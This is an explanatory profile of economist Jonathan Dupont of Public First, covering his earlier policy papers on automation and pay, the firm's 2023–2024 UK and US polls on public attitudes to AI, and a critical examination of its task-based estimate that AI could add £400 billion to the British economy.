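# Jonathan Dupont, economist and partner at Public First

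## What did Jonathan Dupont do before working on AI?

Jonathan Dupont is an economist and a partner at Public First, a British consultancy that runs opinion polls, builds economic models and writes policy papers, mostly for paying clients. People who follow public opinion about artificial intelligence most likely know his name from two Public First polls he co-wrote, in 2023 and 2024. The firm has also estimated AI's value to the economy in reports for Google. Dupont previously worked in politics and think-tank research, where he wrote about low pay, productivity, foreign aid and government computer systems. A 2015 paper from that work includes a chapter on AI and whether machines were about to take over jobs in the middle of the pay scale.

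### Early career and two books

Dupont read Philosophy, Politics and Economics at Oxford, according to the author's note in Dupont's *No Worker Left Behind* (2015). Short biographies such as Public First's *Jonathan Dupont* list three jobs before the think tank: parliamentary researcher, independent economic researcher, and analyst for a campaign called "There is Nothing British about the BNP". The BNP, or British National Party, is a far-right party that was most successful around 2009, when it won two seats in the European Parliament. Maurice Cousins led the campaign and later became Public First's head of campaigns. Cousins's biography on Public First's *Team* page credits the campaign with the 2010 defeat of Nick Griffin, who was then the BNP's leader, but it is not a neutral source.

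A fuller author's note in Dupont's *The Impact of UK Development Aid Research Spending* (2016) helps establish the order of events. The BNP campaign came first, along with a post as economics analyst at Westbourne Communications, a London public affairs agency. Dupont then worked on two books and a paper about fiscal rules with Kwasi Kwarteng, the Conservative MP who was briefly Chancellor of the Exchequer in 2022. The paper was for the Institute of Economic Affairs (IEA), a free-market think tank. According to Policy Exchange's *Jonathan Dupont* page, he became a research fellow at the centre-right London think tank in April 2014. By May 2018 he held posts at both Policy Exchange and Public First, though neither employer's page gives the year he joined Public First.

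Dupont's biographies consistently say he co-wrote *Gridlock Nation* with the MP Kwasi Kwarteng, though one bookseller lists only Kwarteng as the author. The book, which Biteback published in 2011, is about why the British spend so much time stuck in traffic. It argues that Victorian Britain had the finest transport system in the world and blames a century of central planning for its decline.

The second book extends the first book's skepticism of planning to the whole economy. Dupont edited *A Time for Choosing* (2015) with Kwarteng and Ryan Bourne for the Free Enterprise Group of Conservative MPs. The IEA hosted the launch that June and, in its invitation, *Book Launch* (2015), billed the book as an alternative manifesto for a leaner state and more private enterprise.

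The editors were optimistic about technology. In *The Innovation Economy*, the book's chapter on the subject, Kwarteng, Bourne and Dupont (2015) disputed the fear that Britain had settled into a "new normal" of low productivity. They thought a creative, high-skilled economy stood to gain from whatever came next, provided the government did not try to plan for it or pick the winning industries, because that restricts the competition that raises productivity. They blamed regulation for leaving banking, utilities and the media to a few large firms, and they wanted it to be easier to start new ones. The chapter carries the names of the group and all three editors, so it is impossible to tell how much of this is Dupont's own view. It cites Tyler Cowen's *Average Is Over*, a book about what clever machines will do to the middle of the labour market, and Dupont borrowed that title, with a question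 mark, for a chapter of his own in the same year.

### Automation and low pay

That chapter is in *No Worker Left Behind*, which Dupont wrote alone. In the paper, he mostly rejects the common complaint that growth no longer reaches ordinary workers. He points out that the real disposable income of the poorest fifth of British households rose by 86% between 1977 and 2013, and that most measures of inequality had been flat for twenty years. He was more worried about "hollowing out", the loss of routine, middling jobs to machines and foreign trade while jobs at the top and the bottom multiply. Between 1979 and 1999, the number of care assistants and software engineers in Britain grew roughly fivefold, while the number of coal miners fell by 93%. This raised the question of whether AI would speed up the change.

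Dupont sketched three futures. In the first, "Rise of the Robots", machines take most middle and bottom jobs. He cited a survey in which AI experts judged human-level AI more likely than not by 2050, and an estimate by the Oxford researchers Carl Frey and Michael Osborne that 35% of British jobs were at high risk of automation. In the second, "Steady as it Goes", current trends continue. He argued that this was the least bad guess because experts had kept predicting for half a century that human-level AI was fifteen to twenty-five years away.

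The third future, "Rise of the Workers", depends on the idea of a general purpose technology, one that changes production across the whole economy, as electricity and the computer did. Dupont drew on an argument by the economist Paul Beaudry and two colleagues that information technology is a general purpose technology that develops in two stages. At first it requires heavy investment, and the gains go to people who own capital or have scarce skills. Once it matures, the effect may reverse. A moderately trained worker with a tablet and the right software could then do much of what a lawyer, an accountant or a doctor does, and AI would narrow earnings gaps among everyone below the very top.

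His own forecast was closer to the middle, at about 45% of jobs. He reached it by adding half of the 23% at medium risk to the 35% at high risk. That shift would be large, around 30% bigger than Britain's move into services since 1971, but similar in kind and spread over decades. He expected routine work and work that depends on moving around the physical world to go first. He thought social and creative work would remain "resolutely human", since programs had been imitating conversation for fifty years without getting much better at it.

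Language models learned to converse, write and program long before robots could work reliably in an ordinary kitchen, so the jobs Dupont thought safest turned out to be among the most exposed. Many others thought the same, and he did say that the future was unknowable and that none of his scenarios was implausible. But his later work on AI started from a fairly conservative view of what the machines would be able to do.

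He proposed that everyone in full-time work should get a "Living Income", a remedy meant to work in any of the three futures. It would be enough to reach the Minimum Income Standard, what panels of the public judge a person needs for an acceptable standard of living. For a single adult without children, that was about £270 a week. A full-time worker on the minimum wage took home roughly three quarters of that.

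Dupont opposed forcing employers to raise wages. He measured the minimum wage by its "bite", its size relative to the average hourly wage. The bite was 53% across the economy, but already 78% in social care and 92% in cleaning, two trades where it has always been hard to get more output from an hour's work. He argued that a compulsory rise would mean lower profits, higher prices or fewer jobs, and would give supermarkets another reason to replace checkout staff with machines. Over half of the gain would go to the Treasury, through higher tax receipts and lower benefit payments.

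So Dupont proposed cutting low earners' taxes instead. He wanted to raise the earnings thresholds for Income Tax and National Insurance, the payroll levy that funds state benefits, to the annual equivalent of a full-time minimum wage, so that a worker on that wage would pay neither. Even untaxed, forty hours at the £6.50 minimum wage of the time came to £260, a little short of the target, so Policy Exchange's *No Worker Left Behind* summary adds "targeted increases in Universal Credit", the main working-age benefit. In an article for the website ConservativeHome, *The next big idea for the centre-right should be a living income* (2015), Dupont put the cost at around 2% of GDP and thought it affordable by about 2025. He also wrote that mass automation was "probably still at least a decade or so away", which left time to prepare.

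The rest of the package was smaller: an online learning account for everyone at eighteen, free access to accredited online courses, and a new generation of Premium Bonds, the British savings scheme that pays prizes instead of interest. The bonds were meant to help more people own some capital, in case its owners gained most from automation. He rejected a universal basic income, arguing that Britain was a long way from having no jobs and that work requirements help people off welfare. The government soon took an approach he had argued against. Its Summer Budget of 2015 announced a compulsory National Living Wage, and Dupont was one of the two people who analysed it for Policy Exchange.

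### Productivity and research

Dupont held that pay follows productivity in the long run, which made the larger question why British productivity had stopped growing. He and Richard Howard, the head of Policy Exchange's environment and energy unit, examined that question shortly after Theresa May's government had promised a new industrial strategy. Their paper, *The New Industrial Strategy* (Dupont and Howard, 2016), set out four problems, labelled productivity, place, innovation and environment. The typeset edition (Dupont and Howard, 2017) makes the same argument.

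It is a scoping paper that spends more time diagnosing problems than proposing solutions. They found that Britain's best firms did well, but a long tail of badly managed ones dragged the average down. Britain's second cities were also too small. Birmingham and Manchester each produced about 3% of national output, while second and third cities across the OECD, a group of rich countries, averaged 9% and 5%. Across those countries, growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth not explained by added labour and capital, fell from 2.5% a year in the 1950s to zero in the 2000s. They suspected that overcautious regulation was much of the reason.

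Dupont and Howard softened the 2015 book's flat opposition to picking winners. They thought that governments sometimes cannot avoid it, because every decision about science or infrastructure favours somebody, and that the real skill is dropping the losers. They also argued that machine learning would make many services routine enough to automate, helping them catch up with manufacturing, where productivity had grown almost twice as fast since 1948. This is a large hope for an economy that is mostly services, and it is close to the economic case people now make for generative AI.

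Dupont's work on foreign aid was also about the returns to research. *Global Britain, Global Solutions* (Dupont, Lomborg and colleagues, 2017) recommended that the UK double the share of its aid budget that goes to research and development, from 5% to 10%. Policy Exchange's website credits the report to Dupont, but the title page also names three people from the Copenhagen Consensus Center, a think tank that ranks ways of doing good by cost and benefit. The center consulted 32 academics and specialists, gathered between 70 and 100 ideas for research, and estimated costs and benefits for 40 of them. All but two met the test of returning at least five pounds for each pound spent. That pass rate is suspiciously high, though less so given that experts had put the ideas forward as promising and that the estimates were rough (the return on an affordable asthma treatment was estimated at anywhere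 from 6 to 600).

To get the research done, Dupont and his colleagues favoured advance market commitments, in which a government promises to buy a product such as a malaria vaccine at a set price if someone invents it. In the report, they also described AI as a "leapfrog" technology. Many African countries had gone straight to mobile phones without laying landlines, and they suggested that British expertise in machine learning might similarly help poor countries get round weak infrastructure or weak government.

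Dupont's own briefing from the year before shows how he liked to work. He took published estimates of what health research achieves per thousand dollars and applied them to the roughly £1.5 billion he expected the government to add. He estimated that the money would save between 650,000 and 6.7 million lives, with a central figure of 2.4 million. He called this an order of magnitude estimate, which is fair, because its accuracy depends on the published figures, and several of those came from bodies set up to promote vaccines and new drugs.

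### Digital government

In *The Smart State* (2018), the last of his major papers and the closest to his later work on AI, Dupont asked why computers had done so much for private firms and so little for the state. Private productivity had typically risen by about 2% a year, while public sector productivity did not rise at all between 1997 and 2010. The work of nurses and teachers is hard to automate, public services face little competition, and a top-down system cannot easily try new things on a small scale. He argued that machine learning could help with all of these problems.

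Dupont applied Frey and Osborne's method to the public sector and found that 33% of its jobs were likely to be automated, almost exactly their figure for the economy as a whole. The public sector employed many people besides nurses, who made up only about a quarter of the health service's 1.2 million staff in England. Another million people worked in public administration. Dupont accepted that the 33% might be too high, but said the comparison was what mattered, because if the state was as open to automation as the rest of the economy, it need not lag behind forever.

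His central proposal was a single Digital Government Account, where each citizen would see who held their data, decide who could use it, and opt in to new services. The Government Digital Service, the team behind the GOV.UK website, would build it and score each department every year on its progress. Dupont wanted to move that team from the Cabinet Office to the culture and digital department, a step the trade site UKAuthority called controversial in *Think tank calls for open platform in government*. He also asked for a five-year government lab for AI and machine learning, and contracts that pay suppliers by results.

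Some of the supporting evidence is thin. Dupont based the savings from online doctors on Babylon's estimate that it could deal with 85% of enquiries, and Babylon was selling the service. The paper also had a sponsor, Fujitsu, a large supplier of computer systems to the British state.

### Public First

The author's note in *The Smart State* also lists Dupont as director of research and policy at Public First. Several of the firm's senior people had worked at Policy Exchange too, including James Frayne, later Public First's chairman, whom *The Smart State* thanks as a colleague there. Rachel Wolf, the chief executive, co-wrote the 2019 Conservative manifesto, though the staff also includes former advisers to Labour and the Liberal Democrats. The firm combines polls, focus groups, economic modelling and policy advice in its work on education, energy, housing, technology and public services.

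Much of this is commissioned research, meaning a study that a client pays for, often a client with an interest in the result. The clients listed in the biographies on the Public First page include Google, Meta, Uber, Sky and Pearson in technology and media, the trade bodies for banks and for drug companies, and charities such as the Wellcome Trust and the Prince's Trust. The head of the technology team describes the work for the first five as helping them "to develop compelling policy positions". Dupont had done sponsored work before, as the Hadley Trust had supported *No Worker Left Behind* and the Gates Foundation had supported the aid report. But Policy Exchange is a charity that says it has full editorial control over what it publishes, while a consultancy's clients are its customers. A paid study can be sound, but the client chooses the question, so it is worth considering which questions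 nobody paid to have studied.

The people who answer a poll never exactly match the country's population. In a nationally representative poll, the pollster selects or weights the sample to match the population on traits such as age, sex and region. If women are 51% of adults but only 45% of those who answered, the pollster counts each woman's answers 51/45, or about 1.13, times, and each man's a little less than once. This corrects only for the traits the pollster matches. If people who enjoy new technology are more likely to fill in online surveys, a sample with the right mix of ages and sexes can still overstate how much the public likes AI.

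Public First belongs to the Market Research Society, the professional body for researchers, and to the British Polling Council, which requires pollsters to publish their questions, data tables and client's name when a poll becomes public. Outsiders can therefore check what respondents read before they answered, which can matter a good deal when the subject is as unfamiliar as AI.

Dupont's title at the firm is "Partner, Data & Economics". Another partner, Seb Wride, has led the polling team since 2019, and a separate group of economists builds the models. Only the Public First polls and estimates that carry Dupont's name can therefore safely count as his.

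## What did the AI polls that Dupont co-wrote ask and find?

Public First polled people in Britain and the United States about AI in 2023 and again in 2024, and published a report on each poll. Dupont is the first-named author of all four reports, which share the title *What does the public think about AI?* The first British report (Dupont, Wride and Ali, 2023) covers an online survey of 2,003 UK adults that ran from 8 to 14 March 2023. The chatbot ChatGPT was then less than four months old, and its maker, OpenAI, released a much stronger model, GPT-4, on the poll's last day. Only 32% of respondents had used ChatGPT.

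The tables for the American survey (Public First, 2023) have 164 entries, on subjects ranging from respondents' personalities to whether a goldfish can feel pain. Public First also asked how familiar people were with "Panagosha", apparently an invented word meant to catch people who claim to have heard of everything.

### Samples and weights

Public First weighted the answers by raking, also called iterative proportional fitting. For the British poll, the pollster adjusts the weights to match the population by age and gender, then by region, and then by social grade, a British ranking of households by occupation. Adjusting for one characteristic can slightly upset the match on another, but repeating the steps shrinks these errors until all the totals match at once.

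Only 134 of the 2,052 Americans in the 2023 poll were Hispanic. Public First weighted them to count as 378, so each one's answers counted nearly three times, while a white respondent's counted about 0.8 times. This corrects the ethnic proportions but doesn't add any new opinions. By a standard formula, the uneven ethnic weights alone make the American sample about as informative as an evenly weighted one of 1,650.

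Public First partnered with the Center for Data Innovation on the 2024 round. The center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. ITIF says in its press release on the British results, *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI*, that it promotes policies that "accelerate innovation" and that the survey covered over 2,000 UK adults. But the tables Murphy (2024) published in *New Polling on attitudes towards AI in the UK and US* cover 1,010 UK adults and 1,007 Americans, all questioned in early May. In the new British report, Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024) mention four polls across the two countries, which probably explains the difference. If Public First split its questions between two samples in each country, some 2024 figures come from half as many people as the 2023 ones.

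Dupont, Wride and colleagues (2023) and Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024) wrote the American reports. The main results in the two countries were:

| | UK 2023 | UK 2024 | US 2023 | US 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to increase unemployment | 64% | 66% | 53% | 59% |
| Expect AI as smart as a human by the end of the 2030s | 49% | 47% | 56% | 55% |
| Think trying to create a superintelligence is a good idea | – | 21% | – | 23% |
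| Would put staying at the frontier first | – | 39% | – | 43% |
| Would put responsible development first | – | 43% | – | 35% |
| See a sizeable risk of extinction from AI (wording changed in 2024) | 21% | 24% | 19% | 22% |

### Jobs

British opinion on AI and jobs hardly changed between the two polls. In 2023, 64% expected AI to increase unemployment and 57% wanted governments to try to stop it taking human jobs. A year later the figures were 66% and 56%. Americans started out less worried, but their figure rose from 53% to 59%, which is probably too big a change to be chance if Public First asked the same question both times.

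People were less worried about their own jobs. In 2023, 40% of British workers thought an AI could do their job better than them within ten years, but only 30% of respondents thought their job would disappear completely if that happened, while 27% expected to work fewer hours.

In their 2024 summary, Dupont and colleagues wrote that just 5% of UK adults thought AI was likely to increase wages. The question had asked people to pick, from a list, what could be important benefits of AI, and ITIF described the result more accurately, as 5% listing higher wages among them. People who didn't pick higher wages may have found other options more interesting. Dupont and colleagues had made much the same point in a 2023 footnote, warning that people don't always select everything they agree with.

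### Regulation

The most popular policy in the 2023 British poll was a new government agency to regulate AI models, similar to the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), which licenses drugs in Britain. Support was 62%, with a majority in every group tested by age, class, party or Brexit vote. Only 20% thought banning new AI research was a good idea, and 42% wanted the government to spend more on it.

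Respondents rated each policy from 1, a very bad idea, to 7, a very good one. The comparison with the MHRA helps people picture what they are rating, but it probably also leads them to credit the new agency with some of the MHRA's reputation. The American version made the comparison with the Food and Drug Administration instead, and the figure there was 50%.

For 2024, Public First changed the answer options to let people say that a policy should happen now, that they were open to it later, or that it was a bad idea. In Britain, 76% wanted clear labels on AI-generated content now, 70% wanted AI companies to be legally liable for harm, and 63% wanted someone to keep track of the data centres and chips that could be used for advanced AI. The 76% for labels and the earlier 62% for a regulator measure support for different policies on different scales, so they don't show that demand for regulation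 grew.

The questions about these policies involved no trade-off. A majority (56%) also agreed that the government should move cautiously before making new laws, in case of unintended consequences, but it is easy to agree with both that and a long list of new rules. To find out how strong the support was, Dupont and colleagues added a question with a trade-off. It asked whether the UK should stay at the technological frontier, building new systems rapidly so as to have the most powerful ones in the world, or develop AI responsibly, even if that meant slowing down and letting countries like China take the lead.

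Among Britons, 39% chose the frontier and 43% chose responsible development, with 18% unsure. The margin of error on that gap is about 4 points with 2,000 respondents and more than 5 with 1,000, so the lead could be chance. Americans favored the frontier by 43% to 35%, a gap less likely to be chance. Both options are loaded, one with the word "responsibly" and the other with the threat of China, and softening either phrase might well change which option wins.

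### Human-level AI and superintelligence

The polls also asked when an AI "as smart as a human" would first exist. The authors treat this as a question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a human across cognitive tasks. In Britain, 49% of respondents in 2023 and 47% in 2024 expected it by the end of the 2030s.

If a pollster picks 2,003 people at random and 49% say yes, the standard error (the typical size of a chance miss) is the square root of 0.49 × 0.51 ÷ 2,003, or about 1.1 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual margin of error, about 2.2 points either way, which should capture the true figure 19 times out of 20. A comparison of two polls combines two such errors, which sometimes cancel out, so the margin on the difference is the square root of 2.2² + 2.2², or about 3.1 points. If only 1,010 people answered in 2024, it is 3.8. Either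 way, a drop of 2 points could be due to chance. The rise from 38% to 54% in the share who said AI was developing faster than they had expected is too large to be explained by chance.

The polls' real uncertainty is also a little larger than calculated here, though it is hard to say by how much. The calculation is for a random sample with equal weights, but Public First surveyed people online and then weighted the responses.

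What people meant by "as smart as a human" is less clear. In 2023, the most common answer was that such an AI would have to feel emotions (49%), compared with 46% for holding a conversation and 44% for being creative. 21% thought AI this smart already existed. Dupont and colleagues noted that the public's typical date for it, in the 2030s, matched a leading prediction market and was much earlier than 2059, the date AI experts had given in a recent survey. But the match with the market means little if half the public was forecasting an AI that feels emotions.

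Only 16% of respondents thought an AI as smart as a human should be treated equally to humans, compared with 30% for one that felt pain as humans do.

In 2024 Public First also asked about superintelligence, an AI significantly more intelligent than any human. Only 21% of UK adults thought trying to create one was a good idea. According to the PDF edition, by Dupont, Baron and colleagues (2024), 51% called it a bad idea and 60% called it dangerous. Four in ten had not known that leading AI companies were trying to create one.

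Yet when asked about the pace of "advanced AI", 40% wanted to slow down, 35% were happy with the current pace and 10% wanted to speed up. So nearly half the public would let the work continue at least as fast as before, though far fewer liked the companies' stated goal for it. Perhaps people had not connected the work with that goal, or perhaps "advanced AI" just sounds milder.

### The extinction question

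The 2023 poll asked people to estimate the risk that "an advanced AI causes humanity to go extinct in the next hundred years". In Britain, 21% of all respondents put it at 10% or more. The figure was 27% among those who gave an opinion, which implies that a little over a fifth of the sample had none. Around half of those with an opinion put the risk below 1 in 100. The report's summary presents that half alongside the 21% as if both were shares of all respondents, but the half is closer to 40% of all respondents.

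The 2024 figure was slightly higher, at 24%, but this doesn't show a trend because the question had changed. The 2024 question was about a superintelligence, which sounds more dangerous than an advanced AI, and this pushes the figure up. It was also about a risk greater than 10%, which pushes the figure down, because people who thought the risk was exactly 10%, a natural number to pick, were counted only in the first poll.

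The percentage itself is also somewhat doubtful. The 2024 poll asked the same question about other dangers, and AI came ten points above an asteroid strike and ten points below climate change. About 14% of UK adults therefore saw a greater than 10% chance of an asteroid wiping out humanity within a century, when the real chance is minute. Many people seem to use "more than 10%" to mean that something could happen. The ranking is probably more reliable than the percentages, but it can shift too. When the 2023 poll asked which dangers might really cause a breakdown of civilisation, AI came last on the list, at 20%.

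### What the authors said themselves

Some of the strongest statements about AI risk in these reports come from the authors rather than respondents. In 2023 Dupont and colleagues wrote that "we do not understand how to align AIs", meaning that nobody could yet ensure that AI systems pursue only the goals people intend. They added that AI could be an extremely powerful weapon in hostile hands. Among respondents who thought extinction highly unlikely, only 12% doubted that advanced AI would arrive within a hundred years, while 61% thought something else was more likely to destroy civilisation. The authors called these answers "not necessarily reassuring".

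They also wrote that AI had long seemed likely to be the next general purpose technology and had now "crossed a threshold" into practical, economically significant use. This is a change of tone from 2015, when Dupont thought the least bad guess was that existing trends would continue. Dupont was willing to sign the reports, but each has three to five authors, and Dupont might have written something different alone.

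In 2024, Dupont and his co-authors wrote that the public thought AI models were good at maths and weak at sounding sympathetic, which they called almost the opposite of the truth. Their judgement about maths is now out of date, because models have since become very good at it.

The Center for Data Innovation wrote the forewords. In the 2024 American report, its director, Daniel Castro, complained that the media regularly vilify AI and the companies that make it, and hoped that public support would follow as people used AI more.

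### The American polls and the 2025 event

The share of Americans who felt worried about AI rose from 32% in the first poll to 37% in the second, according to ITIF's *Public Opinion on AI Divided* (2024). Curiosity was the most common feeling in both years, though it slipped from 42% to 39%. The rise in worry is probably not due to chance, but the fall in curiosity could be.

ITIF lists Dupont, as a partner at Public First, at two events on the American results, one on Capitol Hill in May 2024 and one at its Washington offices on 13 May 2025. The 2025 event, *How Americans Feel About AI*, presented a third round of polling. Public First's slides, *What does the public think about AI?* (2025), are mostly headlines. They report that just over 21% of Americans expected AGI before the end of the decade and that a majority still thought AI would increase unemployment. Enthusiasm for acting immediately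 on specific policies had fallen, and more people called the policies bad ideas. Trump voters were more likely to support slowing AI research, while Democrats wanted stronger safety nets.

### Wording, and newer British surveys

Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) warned in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review for the Centre for the Governance of AI, that the results of AI polls depend heavily on how a question is framed, how the sample is chosen and when the poll takes place. Public First's sampling is better than that of many studies. Of 112 studies for which the review had sampling information, 43% used online samples with no quotas or weights. Only 18% used probability samples, the best kind, in which everyone in the population has a known chance of selection.

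Framing is the bigger worry, because the same poll could support several honest but very different headlines. In the 2024 British poll, 38% supported using AI to diagnose patients and 35% opposed it when the question set no conditions. Support rose to 65% if patients had a choice and 73% if a human doctor double-checked the result, while over two-thirds were opposed if patients had to use it.

Dreksler and colleagues also advise readers to check the raw results instead of trusting a summary, and inconsistencies in the Public First reports support that advice. The 2023 American summary says 63% of Americans wanted to ban AI tools from exams, but that is the British figure, and the body of the report gives 55%. The summary also claims majority support for a regulator in every American group tested, which is hard to reconcile with a total of 50%. The web and PDF editions of the 2024 British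 report differ on whether 53% or 56% of people were optimistic about technology, and the British comments in the web edition include one from a man who says the United States needs to be number one in AI. These slips are minor and don't affect the main findings.

Other British surveys have since found similar attitudes. Opinium polled 2,000 people in April 2026 for *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), by The Policy Institute at King's College London, and 57% said AI would eliminate far more jobs than it creates and lead to widespread unemployment. That is lower than Public First's 66%, but the claim was much stronger, so worry about jobs has more likely grown than shrunk. People still worry more about the economy than about their own jobs. While 69% of the public worried about the economic effect of job losses, only 38% of workers worried that AI would replace them.

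The King's survey also found that 41% of people agreed they were afraid of AI, while only 17% said they felt scared in Public First's 2023 poll. Three years of news may explain some of the difference, but Public First had people choose feelings from a list, and more people will agree that they are afraid when asked directly.

The British Social Attitudes series gives better evidence of how views on regulation have changed. In *How political orientation shapes attitudes to AI*, Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025) found that 72% of people said laws and regulations would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62% in 2023. The 72% figure comes from a November 2024 survey of a probability-based panel, which NatCen describes in *How does the public feel about Artificial Intelligence (AI)?* Support was high on the left (76%) and the right (70%), much as Dupont, Wride and Ali had found across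 party lines. On the question closest to the one Dupont, Wride and Ali asked about a new regulator, 58% of people on the left and 55% on the right said a government regulator's approval would make them more comfortable with AI.

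## How does Public First estimate what AI is worth to the economy?

Besides polling people about AI, Public First estimated in *Google’s Impact in the UK 2023* (2023), a report for Google, that AI could create over £400 billion in value for the British economy by 2030.

Dupont may well have contributed to this work, but no byline shows it. *Telling Your Best Story*, a Public First page advertising the firm's impact studies, describes Dupont as "author of multiple economic impact reports" but doesn't name them. *Google's Impact in the UK 2023*, the firm's summary of the British report, is credited to Bezalel (2024), and *Google's Impact in the EU27 2023*, its summary of the European counterpart, is credited to Murphy (2023).

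### Impact reports before AI

An economic impact report estimates how much a company contributes to an economy, and the company usually pays for the report. By 2020, Public First was writing them about Google, Amazon's cloud business, the Post Office and Pfizer. On its advertising page, Public First promises clients "memorable and unique numbers". For Google in 2020, it reported that the average household would rather lose its car than online search.

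The 2023 British report combined market data with polls of over 4,000 members of the public and 1,000 business leaders. Public First estimated that Google's products would help provide £118 billion of economic activity that year. One important assumption is that every £1 a business spends on Google's search adverts brings a net gain of £8. The business is assumed to earn £2 directly from the adverts. For every click on an advert, it also gets about five clicks on ordinary search results, each worth 70% as much, which adds 5 × 0.7 × £2, or £7. The total is £9, or £8 after subtracting the £1 spent.

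Most of that gain therefore comes from free search results, and the 70% is Google's own estimate. The other two numbers date from 2009. The firm also credits Google with all of these sales, though some customers would have found the shop anyway.

Search is free to use, so GDP hardly captures its value to the public. To estimate that value, the firm asked each respondent whether they would rather keep Google Search or go without it for a month in return for a payment, chosen at random from nine amounts between £1.25 and £500. Plotting the share who refuse each amount gives a demand curve, and the amount that half refuse is the median value of a month's search. If 60% refused £20 and 40% refused £50, for example, the median would be somewhere around £35.

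A yes-or-no question is easier to answer than "how much is search worth to you?", and random prices keep any one suggested figure from skewing all the answers. But no money changed hands, and people generally demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it. In *Google's Economic Impact in the EU 2023*, Public First put the compensation for losing Google's services at €160 a month or more. Its 2026 figure for the benefit of Google's free services in Britain is £465 a year, or about £39 a month. The firm may have calculated the two differently, but a gap this large suggests that such figures are rough.

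### From tasks to £400 billion

Public First uses a task-based model, splitting jobs into tasks, estimating which ones AI can speed up, and adding up the gains. It began with O*NET, an American database that lists about 17,000 tasks across some 800 occupations. It used a large language model to estimate how likely AI was to cut the time for each task by at least half. It then weighted the tasks by their importance, frequency and relevance to each occupation to calculate what proportion of the occupation AI could automate.

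Next it combined the occupations by how many Americans work in them and what they earn, and matched them to British ones. Finally it assumed that the full effect would take 10 to 20 years to arrive, based on the history of earlier general purpose technologies.

A letting agent might have three tasks: writing to clients, with a weight of 0.5; showing people round flats, with 0.3; and keeping records, with 0.2. If the language model flags the writing and the record-keeping, 70% of the job (0.5 + 0.2) is exposed to AI.

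The agent would save half of that, or 35% of the working week, only if the weights were shares of time and AI cut the time by exactly half. A task can be important and frequent but still quick. If viewings take up 60% of the agent's week, halving the time for everything else saves only 20%. The saving could also be larger, since "at least half" is a minimum.

Using a language model to sort 17,000 tasks is quick and applies the same standard to every job. But the model's classifications are still guesses, and the published method doesn't check them against the time real workers save. The firm cites a study in which AI cut the time customer support agents took to resolve cases by 14%, far less than half. AI models have improved a great deal since then, so the 50% test looks less demanding now than it did in 2023.

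A bigger problem is that the firm didn't explain in its 2023 method how it converted exposed tasks into a value in pounds. It also didn't publish how much of the effect, which takes 10 to 20 years, it counted as happening by 2030.

Public First explained its method more fully a year later in *Unlocking the UK's AI Potential*, a report for Microsoft. This time it had OpenAI's GPT-4 reason step by step about each task before giving an answer. It weighted each occupation by its share of the country's wages and accounted for labour's share of national income. It also assumed that adoption would follow an S-curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again, over about 20 years from 2022. The resulting estimate was £550 billion by 2035.

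These details allow a rough check on the figure the firm gave Google. On an S-curve that climbs from 1% of the full effect in 2022 to 99% in 2042, about 28% arrives by 2030 and 80% by 2035. If 80% is worth £550 billion, 28% is worth a little under £200 billion, half the figure given to Google. The exact curve isn't public, and a gentler one would narrow the gap. But this curve puts the cost of a five-year delay at about £175 billion by 2035, roughly in line with the firm's estimate of over £150 billion. Even if the effect grew in a straight line, it would reach only about £340 billion by 2030. In 2023 the firm presumably assumed either faster adoption or a larger final effect.

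Public First also used the Microsoft model to argue that fears about unemployment are overstated, because AI could automate most of the tasks in fewer than 4% of occupations. This is weak evidence, because employers could cut jobs even when AI can't do most of the tasks in them. If AI saves a team of ten a fifth of its time, the employer may decide that eight people are enough.

### How plausible is the headline?

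Public First described the £400 billion as equivalent to growth of 2.6% a year. Growth at that rate would make the economy about 20% larger after seven years. But British GDP was roughly £2.5 trillion in 2022, so £400 billion is 16% of it, which is closer to the result of six years' growth. In the same report, the firm calculated that Britain would be just over 16% richer if it had grown as fast in the past fifteen years as in the fifteen before. To add £400 billion, AI would therefore have to make up for that entire slowdown in six or seven years.

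Some of the firm's other estimates suggest a smaller gain. It thought generative AI tools could save the average British worker over 100 hours a year, about 7% of a 1,500-hour working year. Two months later, for the European report, Public First adopted Goldman Sachs's list of the types of task exposed to AI, and sorted 51 broad work activities instead of 17,000 tasks. It estimated a gain of €1.2 trillion, or 8% of the EU's GDP, but gave no date. It is unclear why AI would add about twice as much to Britain's economy as a share of GDP. The firm nevertheless cited its £400 billion estimate for Britain in that report, as one of several showing that AI could have a significant effect on growth.

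Williams (2023) pointed out in the *Independent* article *AI tech shift is ‘most profound’ seen in our lifetimes* that the estimate also leaves out the damage to some jobs and businesses. If some of the people AI displaces stay out of work for long, the net gain will be smaller.

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, also starts from tasks but gets a far lower answer. According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, he expects AI to raise American GDP by 1.1 to 1.6% over ten years. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on each. If AI affects 5% of tasks by value and makes them 15% cheaper, the economy gains 0.75%. If it affects 30% and makes them 50% cheaper, the same formula gives a gain of 15%, twenty times as much.

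Those numbers are invented, but Acemoglu and Public First differ in the same way. Acemoglu counted only the tasks that firms would find it profitable to hand over to AI within ten years. He used existing estimates of the savings, which were based on early AI tools and are probably too low by now. Public First counted any task where AI seemed likely to halve the time needed.

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era and thinks it could well accelerate growth. But he expects "weak links", the steps machines can't yet do, to delay the large gains. A desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner isn't 100 million times more productive. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so even an infinite supply of it would make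 the country only about 2% richer.

According to the blog Conversable Economist (2026), Jones calculated in one illustration that GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs, and that this would take decades. Public First's headline figure requires a gain of about that size by 2030. The blog's author is managing editor of the journal that published Jones's essay.

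The firm's published steps add up gains task by task, without accounting for weak links, the parts of the economy that limit output when they can't keep up with the rest. For example, a letting agent who saves a fifth of the week can't let more flats unless there are more flats to let. Jones and Tonetti used a growth model that does include weak links and found that automation speeds up growth, but "remarkably" slowly.

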